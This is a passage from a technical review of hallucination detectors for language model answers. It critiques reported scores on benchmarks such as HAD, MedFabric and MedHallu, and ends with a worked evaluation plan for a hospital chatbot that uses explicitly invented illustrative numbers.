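| Contradiction of the input | None | 150 | 0.71 |
| Baseless information | None | 127 | 0.85 |
| Omission | Incomplete information | 95 | 0.71 |
| Self-contradiction | None | 152 | 0.74 |
| Incoherent structure | None | 197 | 0.90 |
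| Factual recall error | Misattribution | 66 | 0.36 |
| Factual inference error | Misattribution | 54 | 0.27 |
| Fabricated entity | Fabrication | 74 | 0.81 |
| Invented claim about a real entity | Fabrication | 67 | 0.70 |

The developers attribute the two lowest scores to a lack of background knowledge, which is plausible for a model of this size. However, the scores themselves are doubtful. They average 0.67 when the score for correct texts is included, but the paper's main results give 0.76. According to this breakdown, the detector correctly labelled only 9 of the 54 inference errors, while a confusion matrix in the same paper appears to show 45. The matrix's overall accuracy, 79.7%, matches the figure reported for a different, 8-billion-parameter version of the detector.

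The training labels are also uncertain. Two people checked 1,240 generated examples for the test set and found that only 66% met the criteria. The developers edited or dropped the rest, but only GPT-4o checked the training examples, so perhaps a third of those have the wrong label or contain no real error.

HAD's results on outside datasets may partly reflect an ability to tell who wrote a text, rather than whether it contains a hallucination. Its training data pairs original texts with versions edited by GPT-4o, and much of HaluEval has a similar design. On that part of HaluEval, HAD was 81% to 87% accurate on dialogue, questions and summaries. On FaithBench, where language models wrote all the summaries, its balanced accuracy was 52%, little better than guessing. FaithBench is hard for other detectors too, and GPT-4o got only 56%. HAD was also 80% accurate on a part of HaluEval made up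 of ordinary ChatGPT responses, but only about a fifth of those contain a hallucination, so a detector that labeled every response hallucination-free would do equally well.

Training a detector on many types of hallucination avoids the transfer problem for those types. *HAD* includes no experiment that leaves a type out of training, so it doesn't show how well its detector would work on a type beyond the eleven it covers.

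### Two labels that a detector almost never used

A detector that names types can be much less accurate at identifying the type of hallucination than at detecting that an answer is hallucinated. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested a prompted language model as a detector on questions about US company filings. A generator tried 454 times to write a wrong answer in each of nine categories, and a separate check confirmed 3,654 hallucinations among 4,085 usable answers. The detector was 80.2% accurate on whether an answer was hallucinated and 44.7% accurate on the category.

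The detector correctly labelled none of the 396 cases of "instruction drift" or the 453 cases of "reasoning hallucination" in the data. It never predicted the first label and predicted the second only twice. Chen and colleagues suspect that the prompt's list of possible labels omitted both categories. The detector still flagged 72% of the instruction drift cases and 76% of the reasoning hallucinations as hallucinations, and it gave most of the reasoning hallucinations the neighbouring label "unsupported inference".

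A second version of the detector partly tests this explanation. Its prompt lists eight categories, including the two labels that were missing, and the detector decides first whether the answer is hallucinated and then which category applies. This version correctly labelled 45% of the reasoning hallucinations but only 9% of the instruction drift. A missing label may therefore explain most of the failure on reasoning hallucinations, but instruction drift is hard to identify even when the label is available. The new list left out the ninth category, errors in the style of the original benchmark, and the detector never predicted it.

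The second version was 95.6% accurate on whether an answer was hallucinated and 56.1% accurate on the category. Accuracy would be lower in real use, because the prompt included the correct answer. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because 89% of the answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have been more accurate than the first version.

The first version missed 5% of the errors about regulations, 7% of wrong numbers, 38% of reasoning errors and 47% of benchmark-style errors. The miss rates across all nine categories imply that nearly all of its mistakes were missed errors, with only about a dozen false alarms among 431 correct answers. A lower threshold might therefore have caught many more errors with few additional false alarms.

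### Checking claims against evidence

An evidence check needs no examples of each type, because it only asks whether a passage supports a claim. An invented trial and a wrong mechanism should both fail this test. But the result depends heavily on the passage, as Kwok and colleagues showed by giving two models different evidence for the same MedFabric answers:

| Evidence | GPT-4o, macro F1 | Qwen3-4B, macro F1 |
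|---|---|---|
| The right passage | 91.3% | 71.1% |
| The passage that a search found | 89.5% | 68.2% |
| None | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| A wrong passage | 47.2% | 35.0% |

The paper's abstract describes a fall from 91% to 35%, but this combines GPT-4o's best score with Qwen3-4B's worst. GPT-4o itself fell to 47%.

Kwok and colleagues conclude that a detector relies on the wrong passage and is misled by it. Another explanation also fits Qwen3-4B's score, which is close to the 33.3% a detector would get by giving every answer the same label. A passage about another subject supports neither the correct answer nor the altered one, so a detector that flags everything the passage doesn't support would flag both. By the standard of faithfulness, it would be right. It lacks a third option for cases where the passage doesn't settle the question.

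Searching was unusually easy in this experiment. Each question had one closely matching passage, and a simple search based on shared words found it 93% to 97% of the time. A hospital's document collection would probably contain many passages about the right drug but the wrong patients, which would make searching harder.

Kwok and colleagues dealt with wrong passages by letting the detector abstain. Their rule measures how many words the question and the passage share, giving rare words more weight, and sends the case to a person if the similarity is too low. They tested it on a pool in which half of the passages were wrong. The average similarity was 0.37 for the right passages and 0.03 for the wrong ones, so the rule could separate them almost perfectly. Macro F1 rose from 61.0% when the detector classified every case to 74.2% when it classified only half.

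The rule removes the cases with wrong passages, on which the detector scored 33.4%, and leaves them for people to judge. It doesn't make the detector better at judging any particular answer. It would help less with a passage that is wrong but on topic, because such a passage can share several important words with the question, as a passage about penicillin and syphilis does with a question about penicillin and strep throat.

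People can also do poorly on these cases. Three annotators with biomedical training looked at 120 pairs of answers, each with a short piece of retrieved evidence, and tried to pick out the altered one. Their majority vote had a macro F1 of 53.3%, barely above guessing. Kwok and colleagues treat this as a ceiling for detectors that rely on such snippets, but GPT-4o scored far higher with a retrieved passage, probably because the annotators' snippets often left out the decisive fact. The annotators also agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.42), more than they would have by guessing independently. They seem to have often made the same wrong choice, perhaps because MedFabric's pipeline kept only altered answers that looked convincing.

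Evidence also helped HAD, though unevenly. With five retrieved Wikipedia passages, its F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.98 for fabricated entities and from 0.70 to 0.88 for invented claims about real entities, but only from 0.36 to 0.38 for factual recall errors.

### What evidence doesn't reveal

An evidence check passes true statements, so even with a perfect passage it would miss two of the four bad answers about penicillin, the off-topic one about coughs and sneezes and the incomplete "Penicillin kills bacteria". A detector could catch the off-topic answer by comparing it with the question. To catch the incomplete one, it would need a list of what a good answer must contain, here perhaps just the effect on the cell wall, and someone has to write that list or trust a model to do so.

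If evidence mainly helps with false claims, it should help less on MedHallu, which includes true but inadequate answers, than on MedFabric. GPT-4o's results fit this prediction, since giving it the right passage raised its macro F1 by 10 percentage points on MedHallu (from 64.3% to 74.7%) and by 31 on MedFabric. But Qwen3-4B gained 19 points on MedHallu and only 14 on MedFabric. This is a weak test, because MedHallu has unreliable labels and a large share of plainly false answers under "misinterpretation".

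An evidence check and a typed detector could therefore complement each other. The evidence check can handle false claims of any type as long as the search works, and the typed detector can learn from examples to recognise answers that are off topic or incomplete.

### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a hospital wants to check a chatbot's answers to patients' questions about medicines. The following plan would show how well a detector works on each type, whether it transfers to an unfamiliar type, and what to expect in use:

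1. Estimate the mix. People read a random sample of the chatbot's real answers and label every error by type. If they read only the answers that a detector has flagged, the mix will leave out whatever the detector misses.
2. Build the test set. It needs about 400 errors of each type and one shared set of correct answers, prepared under the conditions for a clean test described earlier. With 400 errors, a recall of 0.65 has a margin of about 5 percentage points either way. With 49, as for fabrication in MedHallu, the margin is 13.
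3. Fix the false-alarm rate. On separate correct answers, choose the threshold at which the detector flags 10% of them.
4. Train on all four types and report the recall for each one.
5. Hold one type out. Train again without it, add examples of the other types to keep the total the same, reset the threshold, and measure recall on the missing type. Repeat this for every type.
6. Reweight the recalls from step 4 to the mix from step 1.

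The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented except MedHallu's shares):

| Type | Recall, trained on all types | Recall, type held out | Share in MedHallu | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 0.90 | 0.70 | 76.0% | 20% |
| Incomplete information | 0.60 | 0.35 | 12.2% | 40% |
| Misattribution | 0.75 | 0.70 | 11.3% | 30% |
| Fabrication | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.5% | 10% |

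With MedHallu's mix, the detector catches 85% of errors. With the hospital's mix, it catches

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.71.

Recall for each type stays the same, so the drop from 85% to 71% is not a failure to transfer. The held-out column measures transfer. Recall on fabrications falls by 0.25 when the training data contains none, so the hospital should collect examples of them. Recall on misattributions falls by only 0.05, so examples of those are less urgent. The held-out column is also the best available guide to how well the detector will catch errors that nobody has thought to label, and here it suggests recall between 0.35 and 0.70.

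The hospital also needs to know how many alarms will be false. If 100 of every 1,000 answers contain an error, the detector catches 71 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 correct answers, so only 44% of its alarms are right. If reviewing that many false alarms is too much work for the staff, they can raise the threshold and repeat the calculation. They should then check the recall for each type again, because a higher threshold may miss most of the errors the detector used to catch for one type and hardly any for another.

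HAD's developers could carry out the fifth step with data they already have. A person would first need to check a sample of the labels. The developers would then do 11 more training runs, each leaving out one hallucination type.
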